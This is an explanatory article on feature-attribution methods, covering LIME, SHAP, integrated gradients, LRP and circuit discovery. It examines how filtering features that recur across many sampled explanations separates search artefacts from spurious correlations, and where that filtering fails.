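# Keeping only the features that recur across many sampled explanations of a model

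## What counts as a spurious feature in an explanation?

An attribution method scores or selects features according to how much a machine-learning model's output depends on them. The model might be a network that classifies chest X-rays, with image regions as the features, or a language model, with its internal components as the features. People use attribution because a modern model computes its output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, and a reader can learn almost nothing from those steps about why one patient's scan was classified as "pneumonia". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the most common form, which gives each feature a number for its share of the credit or blame for a single prediction.

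Explanations of a model are often unstable, so a new random seed, another sample of data or a slightly different setting can produce different features. A common remedy is to collect many explanations and keep only the features that recur, hoping to remove the spurious ones. How well this works depends on what "spurious" means, and researchers use the word for two things that need opposite treatment.

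### Scoring features

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the model's internals. Suppose a classifier has labelled a newsgroup post "atheism" and a user wants to know which words were responsible. LIME makes copies of the post, each keeping a random selection of its words, and runs the classifier on every copy. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of each word. The explanation consists of K words, which a lasso regression selects by pushing most coefficients to zero, and their weights, which are then fitted by ordinary least squares.

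LIME draws the copies at random. A post with 100 different words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible cut-down versions, and a typical run queries the classifier on a few thousand. A new seed produces different copies and a slightly different regression, so when two words have nearly equal weights, either may take the last place on the list. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because copies far from the original post get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that LIME explanations have sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

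SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Put more simply, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, notes how far each one moves the output, and averages over all possible orders. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, give a toy case small enough to do by hand. Their model rates a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise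 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the word "nice" adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.1 if it follows "good", which averages to 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 or nothing, which averages to 0.3. Real inputs have far too many features for an exact sum, so the general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate it from a random sample, and chance comes in as it does with LIME.

Integrated gradients, by contrast, involves no random draws. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the real input x. Along the way they add up the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output F responds to a small change in each feature:

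IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Integrated gradients scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. They vary with the analyst's choice of baseline. They can also disagree with SHAP for reasons unrelated to noise. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

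### From scores to a set

Counting how often a feature recurs requires deciding, for each run, whether the explanation includes that feature. The simplest way is to keep the k features with the highest scores. The other is to search for a small set of features that is enough by itself to support the model's prediction. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses sufficient input subsets, a method from *What made you do this?* (2018). A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence above a chosen level when a neutral value replaces all the others. The search starts from the full image. At each step, it tries masking each remaining pixel and permanently masks the one whose loss lowers confidence least, until none is left. The subset consists of the last pixels masked, as many as are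 needed to reach the chosen confidence level.

For the film review above, this kind of search returns only {"nice"}, while the two words with the highest SHAP scores are "nice" and "good". Neither answer is a mistake, because "good" is redundant while "nice" is present but would keep the score at 0.6 if "nice" were removed.

Research on the internals of language models follows the same pattern. Researchers draw the model's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and look for a circuit: a subset of nodes and edges that they credit with one behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which scores every edge on a set of examples and then takes the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. Faithfulness measures how well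 the circuit reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the model. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the experimenter measures it by freezing every edge outside the circuit at the value it takes on a corrupted input and letting the edges inside respond normally, on a scale where the complete graph scores 1.

The nodes need not be neurons. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if few concepts are active at once, so a single neuron may take part in several. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these concepts by learning to rebuild the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats each learned direction as a feature. The autoencoder's training run produces these features before any attribution starts.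 Their looking sensible is weak evidence that the model learned them, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such metrics do not separate trained models from random ones.

### Search artefacts

A search artefact is a feature that an explanation contains because of how the search ran, and on which the model's output does not depend. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, met a vivid case while building an explanation method for image classifiers. They looked for the smallest deletion that stops a classifier from recognising an object, which means finding the mask m that minimises

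λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

The mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). Deleting a pixel means blurring it or blending it with noise or a flat colour. Φ(x₀; m) is the image after deletion, and f_c is the classifier's score for the object. The first term penalises large deletions.

With no further constraints, the optimisation found an easier way to defeat the classifier than removing the object. In one photograph, it added highly structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole standing and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Both masks solved the stated problem, but they were misleading as explanations. Anyone who took the second mask at face value would conclude that the classifier had relied on the sky in the original photograph, when it was responding to marks that the optimisation had added.

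Fong and Vedaldi's remedy was to constrain the mask. They shifted it at random by a few pixels during the search, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and learned it on a coarse 28 × 28 grid before enlarging it. The random shifts rest on much the same idea as the recurrence filter, because they eliminate patterns that work only in one exact position. However, according to *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022), a later version of the method lets the user fix the area of the mask but still yields extremely smooth explanations. Such explanations cannot show that a classifier depends on fine texture.

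Some artefacts look less strange. When Carter and colleagues mapped the pixels that backward selection had kept across the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network's pixels were concentrated along the bottom border because of how the algorithm broke ties. When masking any of several pixels would have had the same effect on confidence, the algorithm still had to remove one, and its rule for choosing favoured keeping pixels at the border.

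### Spurious correlations

The other meaning of "spurious" describes a feature that predicts the label in the data without causing it. A model may well use such a feature. In Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup data, the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "atheism" class. Their classifier reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, and LIME listed "Posting" among its reasons. Although the word has nothing to do with atheism, it belonged in the explanation because the classifier used it.

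More serious cases come from medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia model trained on the pooled data scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Zech and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the sites, but they also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia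 was at each hospital. A tenfold difference raised the score on the pooled test data but not on the Indiana images, as one would expect if the model was using the hospital's identity. The models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* likewise lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a new source.

A filter that removed the hospital from an explanation of such a model would hide what a doctor most needs to know about it. It is also unsafe to drop features because they look absurd. Carter and colleagues' networks classified CIFAR-10 images with at least 99% confidence from subsets averaging under 5% of the pixels. People could make out nothing in these scattered dots, but new networks trained only on them lost little accuracy on the test images. The dots carry real statistical information about the labels, and the classifiers use it.

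The same mark on the same image can be a spurious correlation for one model and an artefact for another. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every pre-pubescent patient in a bone-age dataset and trained a model on the altered dataset. To check that the model relied on the tag, they added it to untagged images that the model had put in another class and counted how often the prediction switched to "pre-puberty". They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if less than 10%. Then they ran four gradient-based attribution methods on tagged images and compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where unrelated natural images score below 0.005.

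Across this task and two others, maps scored between 0.47 and 0.88 for the spurious models and between 0.41 and 0.81 for the normal models, which ignored the tag. For plain gradients on a dog-breed task, the normal model scored higher than the spurious one, at 0.76 against 0.71. The maps could not show whether a model used the tag, but this could be tested by adding the tag and watching the prediction.

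### Three standards for a genuine feature

A feature might count as genuine because changing it changes the model's output, because it is part of the process that generated the data, or merely because it is reproducible.

Intervention means changing a feature or component while holding the rest fixed and measuring the change in the output. It is the natural standard for people affected by a particular model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of SHAP on applicants whom a bank's model had refused a loan. "Interventional" SHAP breaks the statistical links between features, while "observational" SHAP preserves them. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by each version, then reset the top features to their averages one after another. Following the interventional ranking cut the predicted risk of default far more.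 Observational SHAP spreads credit to anything correlated with what the model uses. In a model of five-year mortality, it gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model.

Observational SHAP can credit features the model doesn't use if they correlate with ones it does, which can help a biologist who is using the model to learn about a disease. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response driven by 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 true causes than interventional SHAP did. But correlation is a rough guide to causes, and the method would credit a correlated hospital tag just as readily. Adebayo and colleagues concede that deciding what belongs to the data-generating process ultimately takes domain expertise.

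The intervention standard is also difficult to apply because the answer depends on how one intervenes. Camburu and colleagues wrote a model that scores the taste of a beer by attaching each word of praise or blame to the nearest aspect. Given "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", it should use the first "amazing". But if that word and "smell" are both deleted, the second "amazing" attaches to "Tastes" and the score doesn't change. The second "amazing" then looks sufficient for the score, although in the full review it describes the smell. With a real network, nobody has the rules to check against. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would separate artefacts of perturbing the data from faults in the model or the attribution method.

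The recurrence filter measures reproducibility, as the share of sampled explanations that contain a feature. Each sampled explanation is the set of features returned by one run. Users want features that affect the model's output or matter in the world, and reproducibility is a much weaker requirement than either. A feature can recur just because of how the search works, as when a fixed tie-breaking rule favours the same border pixels in every run. A feature can also be real for one model and fail to recur in the next. One of Carter and colleagues' networks classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8% on the same subsets.

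*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists four ways an explanation can fail. One is estimation error, which is variation across seeds, datasets and settings. Keeping only the features that recur across repeated runs directly addresses this error. It helps much less when the explanation's form is too simple to fit the model, when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, or when the analyst measures something other than what they claim to measure.

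## How are sampled explanations turned into one filtered set of features?

In its basic form, the filter only counts. An analyst runs the attribution method M times, changing something between runs, such as the random seed, and records the set of features that each run returns. The selection frequency of feature i is

sᵢ = (number of sampled explanations that contain i) / M.

The analyst then chooses a threshold τ and keeps every feature with sᵢ ≥ τ. Those features form the consensus set.

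Raising τ can remove features from the consensus set but never add any. At τ = 1/M, a feature needs to appear in only one of the M samples, so the consensus set is the union of all the samples. At τ = 1, a feature must appear in every sample, which gives the intersection. A majority rule lies between these extremes and keeps the features found in more than half of the samples.

### A small example

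Suppose a model takes four features, x₁ to x₄, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) is true, and ignores x₄. In the input to explain, all four features are 1, so the output is 1.

Suppose the attribution method looks for a minimal sufficient set of features. Fixing the values of the features in such a set guarantees the output regardless of the other features' values, and removing any feature from the set breaks that guarantee. This input has two such sets, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}.

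The analyst runs the search ten times. All ten runs return x₁, five return x₂ and the other five return x₃. One run also stops too early and leaves x₄ in its set, which is a search artefact because the model never uses x₄. The selection frequencies are 1 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and x₃, and 0.1 for x₄.

| Threshold τ | Consensus set | Do these features secure the output? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (union) | {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄} | Yes, but the set includes the artefact |
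| 0.5 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} | Yes, and either x₂ or x₃ could go |
| 0.6 | {x₁} | No |
| 1 (intersection) | {x₁} | No |

At τ = 0.5 the filter drops the artefact and keeps every feature that the model uses. A strict majority rule (s > 0.5) would already lose x₂ and x₃. At higher thresholds only x₁ is left, and x₁ alone does not guarantee the output, because if x₂ and x₃ both change to 0, the output becomes 0 even though x₁ is still 1. The intersection of the ten sampled explanations is therefore not sufficient for the output, although each explanation is.

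Counting features one at a time loses the information that x₂ and x₃ substitute for each other. Five runs returning {x₁, x₂, x₃} and five returning {x₁} would produce the same three frequencies, although x₂ and x₃ would then always appear together. An analyst can distinguish the two cases from the original sets, but not from the frequencies alone.

The even split between x₂ and x₃ is also partly luck. If each run picks one of the two minimal sets with equal probability, ten runs split five–five only about 25% of the time. Otherwise x₂ or x₃ reaches a frequency of 0.6, and the consensus set at that threshold is sufficient. With 100 runs, x₂ or x₃ reaches 0.6 less than 6% of the time, so more sampling makes the insufficient answer, {x₁}, more likely. Statistical error bounds for τ limit how many features pass by chance, but they do not make the surviving set sufficient.

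### Percentiles of heatmaps

In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) took percentiles of the scores themselves instead of turning each run's scores into a set of features before counting.

The explanations came mainly from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a network's output and passes it back one layer at a time. LRP divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much they contributed to its activation. For an image, the result is a heatmap with positive relevance on pixels that support the predicted class and negative relevance on pixels that count against it.

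The variation between samples comes from the network itself. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the posterior, in place of one fixed set of weights. Bykov and colleagues drew many sets of weights from an approximate posterior and ran LRP on the same image with each. For ordinary networks they used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different network on every pass. They drew 100 such networks for each image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their method, B-LRP, then computes

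B-LRP_α = P_α(R₁, …, R_M),

where R₁ to R_M are the heatmaps and P_α takes the α-th percentile separately at every pixel. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to other attribution methods under the name Union and Intersection. They call the 5th percentile the "intersection" and the 95th percentile the "union".

If a pixel's 5th percentile is positive, at least 95% of the sampled networks gave that pixel positive relevance. Under the counting rule, if a pixel belongs to a sampled explanation whenever its relevance is above zero, this means s ≥ 0.95. A positive 95th percentile means s is at least about 0.05. The names "intersection" and "union" are therefore only approximate. The "intersection" can include a pixel that is missing from 4 networks out of 100, and the "union" excludes a pixel that is positive in only 2.

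A positive 5th percentile shows that a pixel's relevance is positive in nearly all the sampled heatmaps, but that relevance may be tiny. The percentile is also computed separately for each pixel, so the filtered heatmap can show a combination of pixels that no sampled network produced. For example, if each of 25 pixels lacks positive relevance in a different four of the 100 heatmaps, all 25 have a positive 5th percentile, but no single network gave positive relevance to all of them.

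In one of the 2020 examples, a network classified a photograph as "castle". Ordinary LRP gave positive relevance to both the castle and a gas lamppost in front of it. At the 5th percentile, the castle stayed positive and the lamppost turned negative. The 50th percentile looked almost the same as ordinary LRP. To test the rankings, Bykov and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with random values and tracked the score of the true class. The score fell faster with the 5th-percentile ranking than with ordinary LRP, especially over roughly the first 12% of pixels.

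In 2021 experiments, Bykov and colleagues placed handwritten digits on random photographic backgrounds, so that only the digit carried information about the label, and trained 100 networks from different random starts. With the strict 5th percentile setting, 99.99% of the positive relevance lay on the digit, compared with 77% at the 95th percentile. But the strict setting had worse coverage, with an AUC for ranking digit pixels above background pixels of only 0.16, compared with 0.88 at the 95th percentile. An AUC of 0.16 is worse than chance, probably because relevance on the digit varies so widely between networks that its 5th percentile is strongly negative, while ignored background pixels stay near zero.

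The strict setting was less reliable when the networks came from a Laplace approximation, which samples weights from a bell curve around one trained network. The average share of relevance on the digit fell to 78%, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. A mix of near-perfect scores and zeros would produce almost exactly that spread, so the 5th-percentile map probably had no positive relevance for about a fifth of the images.

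On lung-tissue slides, explanations at higher percentiles agreed better with the cancer cells that pathologists had marked. The AUC rose steadily from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th. Bykov and colleagues suggest using low percentiles to find the regions where the network is most certain, and high percentiles for screening, where missing a small tumour is the worse error.

The same paper also examines a classifier, trained on a standard photograph collection, that earlier research had shown to recognise horses partly by a watermark in the corner of the image. The watermark kept high relevance at the 5th percentile, so this strict setting did not remove a spurious correlation that the model used.

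### Necessary and relevant features

The ten runs in the small example stood in for a complete list of minimal sufficient sets. When the list is complete, its intersection and union have exact logical meanings. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature necessary for a prediction if every minimal sufficient set contains it, relevant if at least one does, and irrelevant if none does. In the example, x₁ is necessary, x₂ and x₃ are relevant but not necessary, and x₄ is irrelevant.

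Some predictions have no necessary features. Huang and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal 1. When all three equal 1, the minimal sufficient sets are the three pairs. Each feature appears in two of the three pairs, so τ = 0.6 returns all three features, while τ = 1 returns an empty set even though each pair is a valid explanation.

*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) defines a feature's formal feature attribution as the fraction of all minimal sufficient sets that contain it. This is s computed from the complete list instead of a sample. The paper's example is a small model that adds up weights from three decision trees and predicts that a person earns less than $50,000 if the total is negative. For one person, fixing education and working hours keeps the total at −0.0010 or below whatever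 the other features are, so those two are sufficient. The only other minimal sufficient set is education and marital status. Education therefore scores 1, and hours and marital status score 0.5 each. LIME and SHAP both assigned some importance to a fourth feature, the person's family relationship, which appears in neither set.

A feature in a set of two arguably deserves more credit than a feature in a set of ten. Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version that splits one unit of credit equally among the features in each set. For x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), this gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0.25 to each of the others. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) notes that the unweighted and weighted versions correspond to two older measures of voting power, the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices respectively. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the two versions were almost identical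 after rescaling.

These shares depend on which combinations of values the analyst allows. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring real constraints between features can produce a very large number of redundant minimal sets, each of which is counted and shifts the frequencies. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which applies the same score to simple machines that accept or reject strings, calls it an unbiased measure of influence, but this is true only when the score is computed from the complete list of minimal sets.

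A sampled frequency estimates the share only if the search finds every minimal set equally often, which searches rarely do. A backward search that always tries to remove x₃ before x₂ will always return {x₁, x₂}, so x₂ gets a frequency of 1 and x₃ gets 0 no matter how many runs the analyst adds. Even with a fair search, x₂ has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in all ten runs, so a frequency of 1 doesn't prove that a feature is necessary. The leftover x₄ shows that a frequency above zero doesn't prove relevance either, unless the analyst has checked that each returned set is minimal.

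Listing all the sets is usually too slow. The search can exploit a link with contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose values would have to change to alter the prediction. In the example these are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. A minimal sufficient set must include at least one feature from each of them, which leads back to {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, proved that computing the exact shares is #P-hard even for someone who already has every contrastive explanation. (#P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a typical hard search problem, and researchers know of no fast method for any of them.)

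A partial list can still give a fair estimate. Yu and colleagues checked this on chest X-rays shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, where a full count was possible. The errors in the estimated shares, summed over all 100 pixels, came to 5.37 after ten seconds of search and 1.64 after 20 minutes. They do not know whether the estimates converge this quickly in general.

### Consensus as a logical operation

*Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of sample, a table of inputs with the model's output for each. "Consensus" here means an operation in propositional logic, not a vote. If "x₄ = 1 and A" and "x₄ = 0 and B" both guarantee the same output, then "A and B" guarantees it whatever the value of x₄.

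In the running example, suppose the table includes the inputs (1,1,1,1) and (1,1,1,0), both with output 1. Combining them removes x₄ and proves that {x₁, x₂, x₃} is sufficient. If the table also has (1,1,0,1) and (1,1,0,0), again with output 1, the same operation removes x₃ and proves that {x₁, x₂} is sufficient. The second proof requires all four combinations of x₃ and x₄, because a missing row might have had output 0.

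Mencía and colleagues combine these proven sets with rows that have a different output:

- A feature is not necessary if some proven set leaves it out. Here {x₁, x₂} leaves out x₃.
- A feature is necessary if some row differs from the explained input in that feature alone and has a different output. The row (0,1,1,1), with output 0, settles the matter for x₁.
- A feature is relevant if it is the only one that a proven set shares with the features changed in some row with a different output. The row (1,0,0,1) has output 0 and changes x₂ and x₃. Of these, {x₁, x₂} contains only x₂, so x₂ is relevant.

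None of these steps uses a selection frequency, which can rise or fall with each new run. Their conclusions hold for every model that agrees with the table and remain true when rows are added.

The drawback is that proven sets are large unless the table covers most of the possible inputs. In a dataset of 59 animals with 16 features, the smallest proven set had 14 features. For 3,196 chess positions with 36 features, the smallest had 31. Only a dataset of cars that contained all 1,728 possible combinations gave short explanations. The smallest set for each car averaged 2.1 of the six features. The method found at least one necessary feature for 7% of the animals, 32% of the chess positions and 76% of the cars.

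An analyst who can query the model can find the necessary features without the table. Mencía and colleagues prove that a feature is necessary if and only if changing it alone to some other value can change the prediction. If such a change exists, fixing any set of features that omits this one does not guarantee the prediction. If no such change exists, fixing all the other features is sufficient, and that set contains a minimal sufficient set without the feature. The example takes four queries. Setting x₁ to 0 changes the output, but setting x₂, x₃ or x₄ to 0 on its own does not, so only x₁ is necessary.

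When each feature takes only a few values, an analyst who wants the logical intersection can test the features one by one and get a definite answer, so sampling is an odd way to look for necessary features. Deciding whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it belongs to at least one minimal set, is harder. Huang and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising an input can never lower the output. Sampling is more useful here, because once the analyst has verified that a single set is minimal, all its members are known to be relevant.

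### Explanations written in sentences

To count how often a feature recurs across explanations written by a language model, a person or program must first decide which sentences make the same claim. Features with a fixed identity, such as pixels or table columns, can be counted without this step.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) presents RashomonLLM, a system that uses language-model agents to sample explanations and filter their features. One agent describes how features relate to an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves a bank. A second predicts outcomes from that description, and a third uses the prediction errors to revise it. The system repeats the process from differently worded prompts and hides a random 20% of the features in each iteration. By default it collects 50 explanations.

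Further agents then merge them in three steps:

1. They split each explanation into single claims, such as "high balance raises churn risk when tenure is low".
2. They match each claim by meaning to a standard proposition and record its support, the share of explanations that include it.
3. They keep the propositions with support above 0.5.

Apart from the matching, this is the counting rule with a strict majority threshold. Prose has one advantage over sets of features, which is that it can express alternatives in a single claim, such as "x₁ together with either x₂ or x₃". If every explanation included that claim, its support would be 1. But if half the explanations mention only x₁ and x₂ and the other half only x₁ and x₃, the majority rule drops both x₂ and x₃, as before.

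Hiding features can also lower the support for longer claims. In Li's formal analysis, each run hides one fixed selection of features. Under that analysis, all the features in a four-feature claim would be visible in only about 0.8⁴, or 41%, of runs, so the claim would normally fall short of a majority even if every run that could make it did.

Li tested how the number of explanations affects the system's accuracy in predicting clicks on a Chinese live-streaming platform. Accuracy was 75.5% with one explanation, 76.5% with ten and 77.1% with 50, and it did not improve further with 100. These figures measure the accuracy of the whole system, so they don't show how often the agents matched claims correctly. Li does not claim that the surviving propositions describe causes.

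The matching agent can mistakenly split one claim into two or merge two different claims. Suppose 30 of the 50 explanations include the claim that inactive customers leave more often. If the agent files 18 of them under "inactive customers leave more" and 12 under "active customers stay longer", the supports are 0.36 and 0.24. Both propositions fail, although the shared claim had a support of 0.6. Suppose instead that 14 explanations include the claim that a high balance raises the risk, and 14 others include it only for new customers. If the agent merges them, the result passes with a support of 0.56, although neither claim had a majority. If the agent also drops the condition, the final explanation attributes the general claim to most of the runs, when only 14 of them included it.

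How the text is split also affects how much support each fact gets. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) gives the example "Harry was born in London in 1980", which contains two facts. Suppose four out of ten answers give this sentence, three give London and 1981, and three give London and 1982. No complete sentence has a majority, but "born in London", counted separately, has a support of 1 because it appears in all ten answers. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) and *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) both look for agreement among a language model's answers to the same question, but they treat each sentence as one fact because splitting every answer with another large model is expensive.

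Increasing the number of explanations, M, reduces sampling noise but does not correct consistent matching errors. A matching agent that consistently confuses two claims will do so with 500 explanations as well as with 50. An analyst can estimate the effect of these errors by asking people to judge a random selection of matched and unmatched pairs, then repeating the count with a stricter and a looser matching rule. If a proposition passes the filter under one rule but not the other, its inclusion in the final explanation depends on how claims are matched.

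## What should change from one sampled explanation to the next?

The recurrence filter can remove an artefact only if the artefact appears in some runs and not others. If an artefact enters an explanation with probability q each time the analyst redraws its cause, its selection frequency settles near q over many runs, and a threshold above q removes it. If the analyst holds the cause fixed, the artefact appears in every run or in none. Carter and colleagues' border pixels, for instance, would pass the filter after any number of reruns.

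What the analyst varies therefore decides which artefacts the filter can catch.

| What changes between runs | What this exposes | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explainer's seed or search start | Features that got in through a lucky draw or one search path | Fixed rules and reference values in the explainer | One more explanation per run |
| Noise on the input | Features whose score depends on a spike in the gradient at one exact input | Distortions that the noise itself causes | Often about 50 explanations per image |
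| The data used to compute the explanation | Features that a few unusual examples support | Flaws common to the whole dataset | A full search per resample |
| The analyst's settings | Features tied to one baseline, cut-off or way of averaging | Errors that occur under every setting tried | Grows with the number of combinations |
| The attribution method | Features tied to one algorithm | Assumptions that the methods share | Several methods, which may answer different questions |
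| The trained model | Arbitrary choices made during training | Patterns in the shared training data | Training every model again |

The first five changes leave the model alone. Retraining is different, because each run then explains a different model.

### Reruns on a fixed model

The easiest thing to change is the random seed. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same loan applicant. SHAP fills in "absent" features with values from a sample of training rows, called the background, and each run drew a new sample of 100 rows. For one applicant, whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, four features each made the top three in three of the five runs, and none did so more often. Keeping features that made the top three in at least 60% of runs would keep all four, but raising the threshold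 to 80% would keep none. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features reached 80%.

Larger samples within each run reduce the same noise. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top three features differed between two runs in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600. But even with 100 rows per borrower, one run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower.

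If an explainer selects the same features on every run, each feature has a frequency of 0 or 1, so filtering by frequency can't separate the features that belong in the explanation from those that don't. In one test in *ITL-LIME* (2025), the features that LIME selected had an overlap of 0.79 between reruns, while those selected by variants that use real examples instead of random ones overlapped completely. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also reports perfect stability for SHAP on two datasets where its output was almost deterministic.

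Hwang and colleagues show that repeatable explanations can be misleading. They replaced the random background rows with cluster centres, which made SHAP much more repeatable, and compared the results with an explanation that used the whole training set as background. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from that reference in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, against 6% with random rows. A compressed background defines a different Shapley value, so the explanations based on cluster centres may be correct for that value, but an analyst could not detect the change by rerunning SHAP, however many times.

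Adding noise to the input helps remove a different kind of accidental feature. In many image networks, the gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical and get the same label. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which suppresses scores that depend on such a change. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 copies, with noise of 5% to 20% of the pixel range. The average gradient over noisy copies is the gradient of the average output, so the result describes a smoothed version of the model around the image. The noise also pushes some pixels outside their valid range, up to 12.62% of them according to *AdaptGrad* (2024). Using more copies does not reduce this proportion, because their pixels go out of range just as often.

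### New data, settings and methods

In circuit discovery, the analyst can resample the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, made 100 bootstrap versions of each dataset by drawing prompts at random with replacement, then searched for a circuit using each version. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either).

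Some of this disagreement is avoidable error. The usual fast method scores an edge by averaging gradients, with equal weight, over steps from a corrupted prompt to the real one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* instead weights each step by how far the edge's activation moves, and the resulting circuits overlap at least as much between data samples, and often more. Some of the disagreement also comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge in the language model GPT-2 small, the standard deviation between prompts was often about half the mean.

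Rewording the prompts can also reveal real differences between circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, using several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. A strict filter across all the prompts would discard edges the model depends on for a whole group of sentences. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, and also used other models. An analyst who varies the wording should check how often each edge recurs within each template before pooling the results.

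The analyst's settings can affect the explanation more than the data does. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, for a task in which the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. One configuration returned a circuit with 10 edges and another returned one with 28. Their overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared edges. Yet the two circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively.

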